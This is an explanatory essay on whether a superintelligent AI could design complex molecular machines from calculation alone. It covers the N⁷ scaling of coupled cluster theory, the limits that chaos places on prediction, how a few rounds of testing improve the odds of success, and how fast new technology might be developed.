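If nobody has measured a property, an AI could try to calculate it. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method, is often not accurate enough for this. The usual more accurate alternative is coupled cluster theory, which starts from a rough solution in which each electron responds only to the average of the others, then adds corrections for electrons that move together in pairs and triples. Chemists call its most popular version, CCSD(T), the "gold standard". CCSD(T) typically comes within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) of experiment, according to *Coupled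 Cluster con MōLe* (Thiede, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026). Errors of that size still matter, because a 1 kcal/mol change in an energy barrier changes the speed of a reaction about fivefold at room temperature.

The computation that CCSD(T) needs grows as the seventh power of the system's size:

computation ∝ N⁷

Doubling the system therefore takes 2⁷, or 128, times as much computation, and making it ten times larger takes 10⁷, or ten million, times as much. If a calculation for ten atoms takes one hour on one processor, the same calculation for 20 atoms takes more than five days on that processor, and for 100 atoms it takes about 1,100 years.

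| Growth of computation | Twice the size | Ten times the size | Gain in size from 1,000 times more computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (methods that ignore distant electrons) | 2 | 10 | 1,000 times |
| N³ (typical DFT) | 8 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| N^5.2 (a neural-network method) | 37 | 160,000 | 3.8 times |
| N⁷ (CCSD(T)) | 128 | 10 million | 2.7 times |

The last column shows why faster computers alone don't help much. When the amount of computation grows as N⁷, where N is the number of atoms, a thousand times more computing power extends the calculation from 10 atoms to 27.

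A single energy calculation on 100 atoms is still possible, since it would take ten million processor-hours, about as many as one of Livermore's three-dimensional fusion simulations used. But a molecular machine and the water around it move, so one calculation is not enough. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (Chan, 2024) estimates that finding how strongly a drug binds to a protein takes about 100 million energy calculations, one for each tiny step of the atoms' motion. At ten million processor-hours each, that comes to 10¹⁵ processor-hours, or more than 11,000 years on a supercomputer with ten million processors. For the same machine to finish in about a day, each calculation would have to take a millisecond.

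### Ways around it

The seventh-power growth in computation is specific to one method, though critics of superintelligence scenarios sometimes end their argument there. Chan notes that electrons far apart in a molecule usually affect each other very little, and methods that exploit this can reduce the growth to N for large systems. The neural-network method in the table comes from *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (2025).

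An AI can also do the slow calculations on small pieces and train a surrogate to do the rest. *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (2025) does this for liquid water, using coupled cluster calculations on clusters of molecules up to 5.5 Å in radius to train a potential that can simulate the liquid. The calculations took 1.6 million processor-hours with strict settings and about 63,000 with looser ones, which is less than three days on 1,000 processors. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (2025) extends the idea to larger bonded structures. Thiede's group trained a network to predict the pair corrections directly. It was trained only on small molecules at rest, but it also worked on larger and distorted ones.

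The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact solutions to the worst possible cases. In practice, people can accept an approximation, specialise in the cases they care about, change the problem or use more computers. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is famously hard, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

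The known proofs about electrons have the same limitation. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007) shows that an efficient version of DFT that was accurate for every system could also efficiently solve every problem in a class called QMA, which computer scientists believe is impossible. But a designer doesn't need accuracy for every system. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) acknowledges that such a proof shows that a limit exists, but not how far away it is. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) looked for signs that ordinary chemistry is exponentially harder for conventional computers than for quantum computers, but found none.

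A recent result shows how cleverness can replace computing power. Bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia with an enzyme that contains a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur atoms, the FeMo-cofactor. Its electrons can be arranged in so many ways that some researchers thought only a quantum computer could find the lowest energy, and a simplified model of it became a standard target for quantum computing. Zhai, Li and colleagues solved that model on conventional computers in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026). They found that the main difficulty was choosing among a huge number of fairly simple states, at least 78,750 by one count. They ranked candidates with faster, less accurate calculations and used the most accurate methods only on the best ones. The estimated error was about 1 kcal/mol, compared with about 63 kcal/mol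 in an earlier attempt.

A superintelligent system would presumably find many more shortcuts like this one. Zhai and colleagues made great progress on solving the model's equations, but the model still has a discrepancy, in the sense used for engineering codes. It leaves out some of the electrons, much of the surrounding protein and the motion of the atoms, and they say that it doesn't describe the real cofactor quantitatively.

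In the travelling salesman problem, mathematicians can calculate a minimum length that no route can beat, so they know their route is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length without driving it. Chemists usually have no such guarantee for molecules. Chan writes that they have no formal theory of the standard methods' errors, only a lot of experience of when the methods work. That experience may be misleading for a new kind of molecule.

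Even the best methods sometimes disagree. Coronene is a flat molecule of 24 carbon and 12 hydrogen atoms. *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules* (2024) reports that CCSD(T) gives an attraction of 21.1 kcal/mol between two stacked coronenes, and that almost 8 kcal/mol of this comes from the approximate correction for triples. Diffusion Monte Carlo, which chemists trust about as much, gives a significantly different answer. *Systematic discrepancies between reference methods for non-covalent interactions within the S66 dataset* (2024) describes the cause as still under debate. Better calculations may well settle the question, but until they do, an AI that needed to know how strongly two such surfaces stick together would have to measure the attraction or choose a design that works with either answer.

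### What chaos rules out

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, which limits prediction even when the equations are perfect. If the error starts at e₀ and grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is

error = e₀ × exp(λt)

The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, so it lasts for

forecast time = ln(E / e₀) / λ

A measurement a thousand times more precise divides e₀ by 1,000, which extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. The forecast gains the same amount of time however precise the earlier measurement was.

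Chaotropy worked this out for a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, which researchers at IBM had filmed with a high-speed camera. Equations fitted to the film predicted the real pendulum's motion for a median of 0.91 seconds. Two simulations that started from positions the camera could barely distinguish stayed together for 1.4 seconds, so even a perfect model could predict only about half a second further. A camera ten times as precise would extend the limit to about 2.5 seconds, and one a hundred times as precise to about 3.5. Predicting a full minute would take nearly 60 tenfold improvements in precision, and seven are enough to shrink an error of one millimetre to the width of an atom.

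Weather is chaotic too, and its small disturbances grow faster than its large ones, so each improvement in measurement may extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added four days, the second two days, the third one day, and so on, halving each time, the total gain would never exceed eight days. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reports a study that put the limit on weather forecasts at around two weeks, even with perfect models.

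Results from an AI weather model have raised doubts about that figure. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used Google DeepMind's GraphCast to search for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts of past weather. Forecasts from those conditions were useful for at least 33 days. But the search used the later weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict, which real forecasters don't have. The new starting conditions also helped less in a different weather model, so some of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors.

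GraphCast may also make the atmosphere look too predictable. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses a version of GraphCast with grid cells about 110 km wide, which can't represent small disturbances such as individual thunderstorms, and limits its conclusions to large-scale weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) discusses the possibility that accurate AI weather models fail to reproduce the growth of tiny disturbances at all. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it was, but nobody has shown that real forecasts can go far beyond it.

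Molecular motion is chaotic as well. Daan Frenkel's *Simulations* (2012) explains that the computation needed to keep a simulated molecule close to its true path grows exponentially with the time simulated. But designers rarely need the exact path. The density of water, for example, doesn't depend on where any particular molecule is. *Uncertainty Quantification in Classical Molecular Dynamics* (2020) recommends running many simulations from slightly different starting points and averaging them, because the averages are reproducible even though individual paths are not.

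A designer can also avoid chaos, as a clockmaker does by using a single pendulum instead of a double one. Where instability is unavoidable, a machine can measure its own state and correct it. If the double pendulum's error grows tenfold every second, a controller that measures it every tenth of a second has to correct for growth of only about 26% between measurements. Chaos is therefore a much weaker argument against designing a machine than against predicting next year's weather.

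A system can't always avoid the difficult regime, because the most useful design may lie there. Chaotropy gives the example of the F-1 engines that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket. Developing them took roughly 3,200 full-scale tests, about 2,000 of which were part of an effort to stop the flame from interacting destructively with sound waves in the combustion chamber. Better simulations could surely have saved many of the tests, but the designers couldn't avoid the problem by removing the flame, because a rocket engine needs one.

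### Zero, a few, or the same number faster?

Hardly anyone argues that a superintelligent system could rely on thought alone or that it would need endless laboratory work. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that such a system would have to do some waiting for experiments. The post on nanobots argues mainly against success on the first try, and predicts that a superintelligent system would learn from much less data than people do. Kelly comes closest to the view that AI would run roughly the same experiments faster, but he also expects it to ask questions that no human would.

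A simple example shows how much a few tests can help. Suppose a molecular machine has 100 new parts, and the AI's calculations are good enough that each part has a 95% chance of working. The parts fail independently, and a redesigned part also has a 95% chance of working.

| Approach | Chance that all 100 parts work |
|---|---|
| One design for each part, no tests | 0.6% |
| Test every part once, redesign the failures | 78% |
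| Test the redesigned parts too, redesign again | 99% |
| Two alternatives for each part built into the machine, no tests | 78% |
| Three alternatives for each part, no tests | 99% |

Two rounds of testing are enough to turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. They take about 105 tests, and the first 100 can run in parallel. The last two rows show the supplement's idea of a device that works whichever hypothesis is true. On paper, it does exactly as well without any tests.

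However, the alternatives have to fail independently, and simulation errors are often shared. If all three versions of a part rely on the same wrong estimate of how strongly molecules stick together, they will probably fail together. If half of the 5% risk comes from shared errors, no number of alternatives can raise the chance of a working machine above 8%. A test can expose the shared error, and a single measurement might correct it in dozens of parts.

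Testing each part isn't always enough either. Boeing tested a 787 wing box to destruction without finding the weakness where the wing joined the body. A molecular machine would need further rounds of testing to check how its parts work together, and its designer would need instruments that can show which part failed.

The two sides therefore disagree about at least two matters of fact: whether existing data and calculations already determine the properties a new machine depends on, and whether an AI can tell where its own calculations are unreliable. If it can, it could choose parts it understands well and test only the doubtful ones. Researchers could study this now by asking AI systems to predict, with error bars, the properties of molecules that nobody has measured, and then measuring those properties. The remaining disagreement is one of degree, over whether a project needs three rounds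 of tests or thirty.

On current evidence, a superintelligent system probably could not design a working complex molecular machine without any new measurements. Today's best methods of calculation are too uncertain for unfamiliar molecules, and different methods too often make the same errors. But the system would quite likely need far fewer tests, because existing AI systems already reduce the number somewhat and a superintelligent one should do much better.

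### Why mathematics went first

AI has solved hard problems in mathematics, where a proof can be checked without a physical experiment. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, was ready the next day and is included in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

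Mathematics suits this approach because a proof can be judged from the proof and the axioms alone. A computer can therefore check an AI's attempts within seconds, and the AI can rely on any that pass. The corresponding check for a molecular machine is to build it. A simulation can replace that check only to the extent that its errors are known, and a search for the best simulated design tends to exploit those errors, as with the fusion capsules.

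The results in mathematics are still relevant to the dispute, because finding better ways to solve the equations of quantum mechanics is largely a mathematical problem, and so is proving limits on the error of an approximation. An AI that can settle decades-old conjectures has a good chance of making progress on both. After 2026, there is less reason to be confident that the seventh power will remain a barrier. But even an exact solution can't reveal that a real sample contains an impurity, or that a reaction made something other than what the designer intended.

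### How fast could the physical world change?

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular machinery within a year or two. Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates its own research. But it says almost nobody has estimated how hard particular technologies would be to develop, even for very capable AIs. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying exactly how many AIs there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would need to develop it.

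Calculations of this kind have sometimes succeeded. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples to make its point. Tsiolkovsky's example also shows that such a calculation doesn't replace testing, since the Saturn V's engines still needed thousands of tests.

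As in the self-driving laboratories, the time needed depends mostly on how many rounds of tests must run in sequence and how long each round lasts. If a superintelligent system reduced 300 rounds to ten, a technology with weekly tests would take ten weeks to develop instead of almost six years. A drug against ageing would still take a long time to develop if each round meant waiting to see whether people lived longer, unless the AI found an early sign that reliably predicted the result. Finding and confirming such a sign would also take experiments.

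According to the post on nanobots, which dates from 2023 or earlier, an AI would need top human-run laboratories for at least several more years, though automated production and better robots could change this. Both have advanced a good deal since then. Robots now run chemistry experiments that AI systems choose, although people still have to clear jams in the equipment. As laboratories need less human help, the argument that an AI must wait for people gets weaker, but chemical reactions and living cells still take just as long.

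Some of the fastest changes might not require new devices. Epoch AI cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system whose capacity could double in a matter of weeks in an economy with plenty of robot labour. At one doubling a month, capacity would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Solar cells already work, so the main uncertainties are how fast robots can mine, manufacture and install, which the first few doublings would test.
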